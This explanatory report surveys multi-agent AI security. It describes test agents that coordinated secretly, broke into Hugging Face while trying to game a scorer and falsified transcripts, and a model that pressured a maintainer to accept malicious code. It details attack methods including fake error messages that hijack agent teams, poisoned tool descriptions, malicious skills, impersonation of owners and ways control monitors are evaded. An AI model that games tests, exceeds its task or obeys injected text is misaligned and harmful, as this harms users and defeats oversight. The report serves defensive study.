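OpenAI had turned off several safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's products, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from other agents, but that isolation failed.

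In OpenAI's later experiments, restoring the product's instructions and surrounding software made agents over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own safeguards, and METR did not check them. But even if they are too optimistic, the incident is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way.

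### What caused the coordination

Both investigations establish that the agents communicated, broke into Hugging Face and knew that they were exceeding their tasks. The reasons for their behaviour are less certain. OpenAI believes that the improvised message board grew out of training in which models learned to work together through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI found that during one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same while the more serious cases increased sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model without this training.

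Impossible tasks also seem to have contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that looked online for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to METR, they had already found a way to produce the required answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test, and neither describes a wish to harm Hugging Face.

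It is also unclear how far the agents corrupted one another. Some justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it. But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have turned cautious agents into attackers or just brought together agents that were already willing to attack. Researchers could test this by running the same tasks with and without the board and counting how many agents attack outside systems.

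METR's findings have limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, although they found those agents often unreliable. The agents being tested had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note.

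### Mythos 5 and public code repositories

Models from another developer have also created their own channels. Anderson reports that on 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a similar incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5. During cybersecurity tests, the model pressured a volunteer who maintained open-source software to accept malicious code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which targets a program's users by corrupting something the program depends on.

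Copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. An outsider who looked only at an account would therefore not know how many agents were behind it. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in the OpenAI incident, and gives no figures for how often it happened. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents in a similar way, but says this needs confirmation.

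A channel between agents is harder to close when it is on a public website. OpenAI could shut down the 311 areas of its own package service that agents had used for messages. Testers whose agents meet on a public website can block their own agents' access, but they need the site's help to remove the accounts and messages the agents left there.

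## Compromised tools and misused authority

A compromised tool is a tool, plug-in or data source that an attacker controls and an agent trusts. If the volunteer whom Mythos 5 pressured had accepted its malicious code, the volunteer's software would have become a compromised tool for any agent that used it.

Suppose Maria's assistant reads reviews with a search tool and converts prices with a currency tool. If a review contains a hidden instruction, the search tool is still working correctly when it returns that review. Replacing it wouldn't help, since another search tool would find the same review. If a fraudster takes over the currency tool, the tool itself can report false rates or copy Maria's card details, and the assistant is safer without it. Unlike either tool, a hostile courier's agent is another party to the deal and can adapt its messages to the assistant's replies.

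A compromised tool is especially dangerous if the agent has used it for a long time. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in tool descriptions and found that agents were less likely to scrutinise them when the tool was familiar, such as a standard file reader, than when it was newly added.

### The confused deputy

If Maria's assistant has access to her bank account, a thief who doesn't may be able to induce the assistant to use that access for them. The assistant would then be a confused deputy, a component with legitimate power that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that power.

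The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics to a system folder that also held the billing records. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one of them named the billing file. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the records.

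Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the customer. The compiler, which nobody had tampered with, could not specify which one it was using for a given task. His solution was to make customers hand over permission to write to a file along with the file's name, so that they could pass on only the access they already had.

An AI agent is easier to confuse, since it reads its owner's requests and strangers' text in a single stream. But some cases are as simple as Hardy's. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that researchers at Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain built-in tasks on a click without checking that the user had made it. Any other extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the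 flaw critical for users who let the assistant act without asking.

### How a false error message takes over a team

In a team of agents, the agent tricked into misusing its authority may never see the attacker's text in its original context. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrated control-flow hijacking, in which outside content changes which agent acts next and what it does. The attacker controlled only a file or web page, and every agent in the team was honest.

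In the simplest version, a user asks the team what a file contains, and the orchestrator sends a file-reading agent to open it. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The file-reading agent passes this message on as its result. The orchestrator accepts it as another agent's report of a technical problem, so it tries another way to finish the task and asks a third agent, which can run code, to run the file. The program then gives the attacker control of the computer.

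The attacker's claim gained credibility when the reading agent relayed it, because the orchestrator received it from a member of its own team. Yang and colleagues describe the failure as a loss of origin, purpose or scope along the chain of delegation. Each step can look valid to the agent taking it, and the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the whole chain.

Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks for building such teams. In AutoGen, they tried three ways of choosing the next agent: an orchestrator with a written task ledger (Magentic-One), an orchestrator without one (Selector) and a fixed order (Round-Robin). They combined two wordings of the user's request with three kinds of false error and ran each combination ten times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the system executed code from a malicious web page.

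| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 |
| Crew AI | 62 | 43 | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 |

GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked directly, and GPT-4o mini did so in 6% of attempts. Three earlier prompt-injection texts also failed almost every time. The models could therefore refuse an obvious request, but they complied when the same action looked like a workaround for a technical problem.

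How often agents ran malicious files depended on the surrounding software as well as the model. When the file was already on the user's computer, agent teams running GPT-4o ran it 97% of the time with Magentic-One and 8% of the time with MetaGPT.

One agent's refusal or warning did not always protect the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and added a warning not to run it. Another agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

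These cases suggest that teamwork can undo an individual agent's caution. The success rates are weaker evidence for this, because the researchers compared different attacks on the same teams and didn't compare the teams with a single agent that had the same tools. A single agent might have believed the false error message too. Yang and colleagues call an effect inherited if it stays largely the same when the agents don't interact, and Triedman's main experiment can't rule out that the attacks' success was inherited in this sense.

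### Attacks on newer models

The models in the table are several generations old, but newer models are still vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) tested plan hijacking, in which an attacker corrupts the plan that divides a task among agents. The attack succeeded in 81% to 86% of attempts on three models, including GPT-5-mini. For every attack in the study, success rates differed by at most seven percentage points between models.

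*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reported lower rates in a six-agent system where the attacker controlled only outside content. Injections between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. Successful orchestrator attacks did the most damage because they turned one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system. The two studies used different systems and attacks, so the lower rates don't show progress.

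Better models may instead make attacks more expensive to develop. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) used an automated search to look for text that would pass from agent to agent through shared material. The search took 4,002 development jobs to find an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped after 571 jobs on Grok 4.6 because of the cost, and they warn that a longer search might have succeeded.

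A high refusal rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an agent refuses 95% of hostile requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An agent chooses tools by reading descriptions that the tools' makers wrote. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software loads these descriptions into the agent's context when it connects to a server, before the agent starts a task. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a description.

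A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never uses it. Suppose the currency tool's description contains a false rule that order confirmations must also go to a certain address. Maria's assistant might follow the rule and send them there with its own email tool. A log of tool calls would then show an ordinary email sent with a legitimate tool and no use of the currency tool.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MCPTox* with 1,348 malicious cases built around 353 real tools on 45 working servers. They tested 20 model settings and counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% against o1-mini, the most vulnerable model.

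No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases. In the other failed attacks, the agent ignored the instruction or called the poisoned tool itself. A failed attack was therefore rarely evidence that the agent had recognised the danger.

The study also found that text from earlier prompt-injection tests, which put instructions in a tool's output, almost never worked when placed in a tool's description. An agent that passes one kind of test may therefore fail the other.

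Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Results from newer models only partly support this. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that websites offer to visiting agents, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two attacks needed only a malicious tool to be present, and the newer models still called it 94% and 100% of the time. Five attacks depended on the tool's description. With the newer models, the average success rate fell by 13 to 18 percentage points for three of these attacks and stayed the same for the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted three of the five completely.

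Understanding tool descriptions better helps a model notice suspicious ones, but not a malicious tool that looks ordinary. A check at installation can also miss a tool that changes later. *MCPXKIT* (2025) calls this a "rug pull", an attack that exploits the trust a user has already placed in a tool, and notes that servers don't monitor descriptions for changes.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a proposed defence that generates a tool's description from its code instead of accepting the maker's version. This would remove instructions that exist only in the maker's description. Because the new description reflects whatever the code does, it could describe a malicious function accurately and still leave the agent to decide whether to use it.

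Attackers can also poison an agent's memory. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026), malicious memories made agents choose a risky tool over the safe default in at least 97.2% of attempts. Agents never did so with harmless memories or none, so the malicious content, rather than the use of memory itself, caused the change.

### Malicious plug-ins

Developers also extend agents with skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, for a particular kind of task. An owner who installs a skill lets its author instruct an agent that may have access to files, email and payment tools. Malicious skills exist outside the laboratory, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines their attack patterns.

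In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), combinations of malicious skills caused unwanted actions in 74.2% of 690 attempts on six models, and in 84.3% of those on GPT-5.4. Owners might not notice, because the agents kept doing their normal work. Attacks meant to cause an unwanted external transfer succeeded 86.7% of the time, but lowered the agents' score on the assigned task only from 77.7% to 76.5%. Another attack kept sending agents back for more work, which raised their token use by a factor of 2 to 36.

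*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) found much lower rates of harm from a related danger, the compromise of plug-ins, software dependencies and release processes. Across nine combinations of model and agent software, these attacks caused harm in only 4 of 45 cases, while poisoned documents and other knowledge sources caused harm in 26 of 45. Each combination faced only five cases of each kind, and the attacks differed from those in the other study, so the results don't establish that plug-ins are safe.

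An attack can also fail because the agent never opens the malicious file. *SkillHarm* (2026) therefore measures attack success separately for runs in which the agent engages with that file. Without this distinction, an agent that overlooked the file could seem as safe as one that read it and refused to follow its instructions.

### Security agents that run the code they inspect

Companies increasingly ask agents to check other people's software for security flaws. In a demonstration for *Double Agents* (July 2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked coding agents to assess an untrusted open-source project. Prompt injections in the project led the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's computer.

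*Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models, including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The products' existing safeguards did not stop it. The agent was a confused deputy, because it read the attacker's text while holding the user's permission to run programs. This combination is hard to avoid in a security check, since the agent has to read untrusted code.

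The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It doubts that human approval would solve the problem, because busy developers may approve requests without examining them. It also argues that agents are unfit for national security work and that better models can't remove the flaw. The demonstration is strong evidence that the safeguards in these two products could fail, but it doesn't measure how often they would or test every way of isolating the agent from the user's computer.

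### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents with broad authority deal with many people. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a Discord chat server and files, and they could run commands and edit their own instructions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper presents eleven main case studies and five further cases in which an attack failed or the agents behaved more safely than expected.

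The set-up was riskier than OpenClaw recommends. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to them through services like Discord. The results therefore apply best to owners who do not follow this advice, whether deliberately or not.

Agents often obeyed people who were not their owners. One researcher complained to an agent called Ash about a lost email, said the matter was urgent and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash supplied records of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email.

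A researcher impersonated Ash's owner by copying the owner's display name. In a channel where Ash had already refused this person, it detected that the account's permanent ID was wrong. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

Harm also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and a link to it was stored in Ash's memory at the researcher's urging. The researcher could still edit the document, so it became a compromised data source, much like a tool that changes after approval. The researcher added rules that led Ash to remove people from the server and try to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the rules,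 sometimes using Ash's reasons for refusing, until Ash complied. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible route to that agent.

In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash to warn everyone about a supposedly dangerous person. Ash emailed the false accusation to its contacts.

The agents behaved safely in other cases. One refused to broadcast hidden instructions meant to make other agents send out their identifiers and spread false information. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher described it as a harmless exercise. An agent that had already disclosed private emails refused to alter the stored messages, although it had the technical access to do so.

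Agents sometimes protected one another as well. Doug recognised that a researcher was making the same suspicious file requests to it and to Mira. It warned Mira, which had already complied. Mira promised to refuse in future, but the researchers found no record of the promise in its memory files, so the promise might not have lasted.

Even a correct refusal could rest on poor reasoning. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents rejected the claim, but they confirmed their decision by asking that same Discord account whether it was genuine. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have given the same answer.

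### What case studies can establish

Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are, so one successful attack can be enough. Ash accepted a false name, which disproves any claim that this set-up reliably protected the owner's authority. The logs show that the failure came from moving to a channel without the earlier history.

The cases don't show how often such an attack would work. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team did not document every failed attempt. Dividing harmful cases by total cases would therefore give a meaningless rate.

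The cases are also not enough to rank the models. Ash, which accepted an impostor as its owner, ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira, which rejected one, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. But Ash received a request in a private chat and the others received an email, so the difference in attacks may explain the results. A fair comparison would repeat the same attacks on each model and report every attempt.

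A series of refusals is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. One agent resisted at least 14 variations of an attack that used false signs of authority. If the attempts had been independent, an agent that gave in 19% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of refusing all 14.

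## Protection through identity, limited authority and calibrated trust

In *Agents of Chaos*, an AI agent named Ash accepted an impostor as its owner, gave email records to someone it had identified as a non-owner, and spread a false accusation. A better identity check might have exposed the impostor, but it would not have protected the emails, because Ash had not mistaken the person requesting them for its owner. It also would not have shown whether the accusation was true, since even a real owner can be wrong.

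### What one agent may assume about another

Trust between agents is what one agent may assume about another without checking. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation that runs every agent can base trust on each agent's origin, while members of a marketplace rely on its terms. An agent on the open internet has neither, and past good behaviour is a poor substitute because a hostile agent can behave well until the stakes are high.

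Suppose the courier's agent sends Maria's assistant a signed message: "Delivery now costs 40 euros more. Please charge the card." A valid signature shows only that the sender holds the courier's key, so the assistant would have to check the new price against the courier's published rates. Even if the price has gone up, only Maria can approve the payment, because the total would now be 620 euros and she set a limit of 600.

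Checks take time and money, so an agent needs a rule for when to skip them. If a reliable check costs c and would prevent a loss of L, the agent should skip it only if the chance that the claim is false is below c/L. Suppose a check costs Maria 50 cents. If all 580 euros depend on a claim, the assistant should skip the check only if that chance is below about one in 1,160. If the claim could cost her only 5 euros, the limit is one in ten. The assistant can therefore reasonably accept a sender's claim unchecked when little money depends on it, but check a claim from the same sender when much more does.

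Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the permissions a task requires, and that the receiving agent verify them when it acts. In their example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

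### Rules that every organisation checks

A company can enforce limits on its own agents, but its trading partners have to trust that it does. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested a way around this in a simulated town modelled on an earlier simulation where all ten Grok agents died within four days. The new town's ten Grok agents could work, talk, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and completed 79 main runs of two or three simulated days each.

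Under the strictest rules, software compared every signed action with a shared rule and refused the four crimes before they took effect. In eight such runs across the first two studies, the software refused 124 attempts and no crimes occurred. Five runs without enforcement in the second study produced 191 crimes.

The absence of crime follows from the design, because the software blocks crimes such as punching. The runs are more useful for showing what such a rule misses. One town with no crime still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. When the researchers allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. Real systems are harder to protect, because an agent needs the same payment or email tool for honest work that an attacker wants to misuse.

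The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation hosted the town and checked whether everyone followed the rules. In others, each organisation ran its own checks, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. In half of the runs, the researchers programmed the host organisation to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the others. Each row of the table covers five runs.

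| Who checked the rules | Conduct of the host organisation | Crimes | Wrongful punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Host alone | Cheating | 71 | 55 |
| Every organisation | Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Every organisation | Cheating | 0 | 0 |

An honest central host worked as well as the shared system, so the shared system's extra mechanisms are useful only if the host might cheat. The agents did little to protect themselves from a cheating host, and none proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. Complaints from the two honest organisations rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, but none succeeded. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the agents to stop reporting crimes once their reports had no effect.

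The shared system depends on organisations not colluding. When the cheating organisation accused one of the second organisation's agents, the third organisation decided whether the report was true. If the third had colluded with the accuser, the two could have had innocent agents punished. A hostile organisation could also use its veto to block everyone else's legitimate actions. The study tested neither attack, and its agents had no means of attacking the protocol itself.

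Two of the authors designed the protocol, although they published their code and data. One agent, Anchor, committed all 71 crimes, and its profile included an instruction to create conflict through physical confrontations. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would break the rules.

### Who sees the request and who can influence whom

Developers can also change which agents see a request and which can communicate with each other. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs on browsing, programming and desktop tasks. In these tests, a malicious user made harmful requests, and none of the agents were hostile. The table shows the percentage of harmful and ordinary tasks that GPT-4o systems completed.

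| Design | Browsing, harmful | Browsing, ordinary | Programming, harmful | Programming, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 92.9 | 9.4 | 58.0 |
| Orchestrator and one worker | 5.0 | 83.3 | 14.4 | 60.0 |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0 | 95.2 | 25.6 | 42.0 |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0 | 97.6 | 17.5 | 48.0 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 95.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 |
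| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0 | 81.0 | 20.6 | 54.0 |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0 | 97.6 | 15.0 | 62.0 |

Dividing the browsing work between two specialists nearly quadrupled the harm. Hagag and colleagues suggest that each specialist saw only a harmless-looking step, such as a click, while the orchestrator split up the request without judging it. In the mesh, where agents communicated directly, each agent saw the whole goal and could refuse it.

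Chains of agents were the most dangerous design for programming. A single agent refused 84.4% of harmful requests at the planning stage, but the chain refused only 8.1%. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in turn, which probably made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification to the later ones. The chain also completed the most harmful desktop tasks of the three layouts, though there were only 44 such tasks. It completed seven (15.9%), compared with two (4.5%) for a single agent.

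The choice of model often mattered more than the design. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browsing tasks no matter how the work was divided, and none of the harmful programming tasks. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of harmful tasks as a single agent and 40% with two specialists. On desktop tasks, however, even strong models became more vulnerable when an orchestrator simply delegated the work.

With GPT-4o, letting agents see one another's full history consistently reduced harm in only one of six combinations of layout and task.

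A layout can fail if the developer misjudges where an attack will start. The mesh did well at browsing because every honest agent could see what the malicious user wanted. But a hostile member of that mesh could message all the others directly, whereas some of the debate networks described earlier resisted an insider that could reach only one neighbour.

### Detecting and isolating a hostile agent

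If an attack gets past the rules and the layout, the owner has to notice it and stop the agent responsible. Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied detection in a version of the town where crimes took effect but any agent could report them. In one condition, a report led to punishment about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over that kind of crime. In the other, the signed record determined whether a report led to punishment.

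The record proved 36 of 39 reports in the second condition, compared with 21 of 50 proven in the first. Total crimes fell from 154 to 118, and they fell in four of five matched pairs of runs. The reduction may be partly due to the prompts, where agents in the second condition read that a reported crime is always proven.

Punishment did not reform Anchor, the main offender, which received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Reporting was also risky, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

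The incentives were too weak to deter intimidation in any case. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points, even if every report was proven. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for intimidation to lose points on average. Even that might not have stopped Anchor, which treated a report as more conflict rather than a loss in its reasoning.

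Anchor also stayed in town with all its tools. It committed 86% of the crimes in this study, so isolating it would probably have helped more than punishing it. But isolation harms honest agents when the monitor is wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are hostile, and a monitor flags 90% of the hostile agents and 5% of the honest ones. If every flagged agent is isolated, that includes 9 hostile agents and about 50 honest ones, so roughly five in six of the isolated agents are honest.

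Detection can fail if the attacker can predict it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a control system that raised a measure of safety from 50% to 96% by making an agent redo suspicious actions and handing critical actions to a trusted model. Attackers that knew when the system would make the agent redo an action did much better, but handing critical actions to the trusted model still worked.

Isolation fails if an expelled agent can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

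### Tracking where information came from

An agent can also record where each piece of information came from and limit what that information can affect. CaMeL, a system described by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, plans the agent's steps from the trusted request alone, so untrusted data can't change what the agent does.

Before seeing any reviews, a planning model would turn Maria's request into a short program: collect offers, choose the cheapest one with delivery by Friday, ask Maria to confirm, then pay. Separate software would then run the program, label each piece of data with its source and block transfers to unauthorised recipients. A review might contain a hidden instruction to email Maria's card number to a stranger, but the program would have no step for doing so.

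CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents exposed to prompt injection, while an undefended system solved 84%. In exchange for this lower success rate, CaMeL provides a security guarantee that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The labels offer no protection if an attacker controls the original request or the software that runs the program. Correct labels also don't make data true, so a shop that lies about its price can still appear to have the cheapest offer. Records may also not carry over between companies. Maria's software can label an answer as coming from the shop, but it can't identify which strangers' text influenced that answer unless the shop passes on its own records.

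### Whether security makes agents worse at working together

CaMeL's lower score is an example of what Peigné and colleagues (2025) called a "multi-agent security tax". According to Hagag and colleagues, Peigné's team measured a trade-off between how robust a group of agents is and how well it can collaborate.

Newer results only partly confirm it. In the browsing tests, replacing an orchestrator and four specialists with a mesh cut the share of harmful tasks completed from 31% to 7%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 97.6% to 81.0%. Adding shared memory to the mesh restored ordinary performance to 97.6%, while the share of harmful tasks completed rose only to 8%. This version was safer than a single agent and slightly more useful, completing two more of the 42 ordinary tasks.

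Programming tasks don't show a consistent trade-off between usefulness and safety either. Systems with two specialists did worse than a single agent on both. When an orchestrator directed one worker a step at a time, the system completed more ordinary tasks than any other design (70%), but it also completed 25% of the harmful ones.

These comparisons are not a direct replication, because Hagag and colleagues changed how work was divided rather than adding defences such as monitors. The loyalty training described earlier made small models leak less and become more useful. Security can reduce cooperation, but the size of the loss depends on the defence, and some changes improve both. Developers have to test a system on both harmful and ordinary tasks, because a high score on ordinary tasks doesn't show how it handles malicious requests.

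### Damage that remains after an attack stops

By the time an agent stops spreading an attack, it may have changed files, given other agents access or placed orders. As with the false note in a shared memory, removing the source does not undo these actions.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

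A record of who created the file and what evidence they used would have made the error easier to find. The organisers banned o3 after it had spread false information for months, but a ban doesn't correct what other agents have stored.

Permissions can also persist after a shutdown. Suppose an attacker takes over an orchestrator that has started five workers, each of which has started three helpers. If the owner shuts down only the orchestrator, the other 20 agents keep running with whatever access they received. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down the whole chain and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails.

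Credentials are harder to withdraw across organisations, because everyone who might accept one has to learn that it is no longer valid. Decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly. If a thief steals a 24-hour credential at a random moment in its life, the thief can use it for 12 hours on average. Shorter-lived credentials reduce this period, but agents with long-running tasks have to renew them more often.

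Decisions are hardest to reverse once another organisation has acted on them. A company can restore its own files from a backup, but it can't recall data that a partner has copied or goods that a supplier has shipped. A cooling-off period gives an owner time to cancel a purchase before it becomes binding, but it can't undo the leak of a medical record, which the recipient can read at once.

### What official and international guidance asks for

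Reid and colleagues offer the Australian government a range of measures and leave each organisation to choose among them. Companies that deploy agents can require human approval for costly or irreversible actions and treat messages from outside as untrusted. Companies need to agree with one another before they can define terms such as "deadline" and "authorised" in the same way, test their agents together, report incidents to one another or keep shared logs that reveal tampering.

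More than a hundred contributors from 13 countries reached similar conclusions after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They ask developers to give agents verifiable credentials that show who authorised them and for what, and to build stop mechanisms that the agents can't disable. They say deployers should renew an agent's credentials when its model changes and decide which actions need human approval. Cloud providers should tie credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. When agents work across organisations, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep logs and human oversight consistent throughout.

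Some of these measures have experimental support. The simulated town experiment tested shared rules and tamper-evident records, but only against scripted cheating. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a test of six agents in which signing messages, recording their origin and cleaning them at each handover cut successful injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. With written instructions alone, 67% of the agents were open to at least one breach of their permitted scope.

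Developers already use some identity measures, but this doesn't show that the measures reduce harm. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that sites can verify where they came from. Reid and colleagues find that credentials for agents on the open internet have mature technical standards but no widely trusted issuer. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates automatically, solved a similar problem for websites.

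The argument for market-wide emergency stops relies mainly on an analogy with financial markets, and joint testing between companies is still at an early stage. Another common recommendation is to mix models from different developers, but this may not protect enough, because the agents in AI Village came from several companies and still accepted the invented list.

Human approval also needs testing, because reviewers may approve too hastily. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload.

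## Whether research that assumes benign agents understates the risk

The benign-agent assumption is that every agent in a system means well and shares the system's goal. An operator who accepted it would have little reason to pay for human review, signed messages or limited permissions. If most research relies on this assumption, operators may be choosing safeguards based on results that leave out the worst cases.

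The argument that research assuming benign agents understates the risk has four premises. The first is that most research makes this assumption. The second is that deployed systems will contain agents that pursue different goals, accept different risks or are hostile. The third is that those systems suffer more harm, and the fourth is that the extra harm comes from interaction between agents rather than from a weakness each agent would show alone.

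A simple formula connects these premises. Let h₀ be the rate of harm when every agent is benign, h₁ the rate when at least one isn't, and p the share of systems with such a member. The overall rate is

(1 − p)h₀ + ph₁,

so a study that measures only h₀ understates it by p(h₁ − h₀). In the discussion experiment by Huang, Zou and colleagues, for instance, 0.6% of honest agents ended on a false answer without an attacker and 44.8% did with one. If one group in a hundred contained an attacker, the overall rate would be about 1.0%, nearly double what a test without attackers would find. If one group in ten did, it would be about 5.0%. Attackers also choose their targets, so p is probably highest where a successful attack pays most.

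### Who assumes that agents are benign

Researchers who study what agents can achieve together commonly assume that the agents are benign, as Hammond and colleagues observed, and developers test teamwork in a similar way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's tests of the model, put the multi-agent tests in the chapter on capabilities. In those tests, teams of agents searched for answers to difficult questions. The system card for Claude Opus 5 also lists multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities that Anthropic tested, along with software engineering and mathematics.

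Developers' safety tests include attackers, but the attacker is usually a person or a piece of text. The agentic safety chapter in one of Anthropic's system cards covers prompt injection and people who misuse Claude's coding and computer tools or use Claude to run influence campaigns. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent test in the system cards published by then, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5. The Arena's agents compete for profit, so even this test has no agent whose aim is to harm the others.

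Security research usually studies attacks. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that 42 studied an attack or another kind of failure, and 16 of those also tested a defence. The other two studied privacy without an explicit attacker. Because the audit selected work on security, it can't show what share of all multi-agent research includes attackers.

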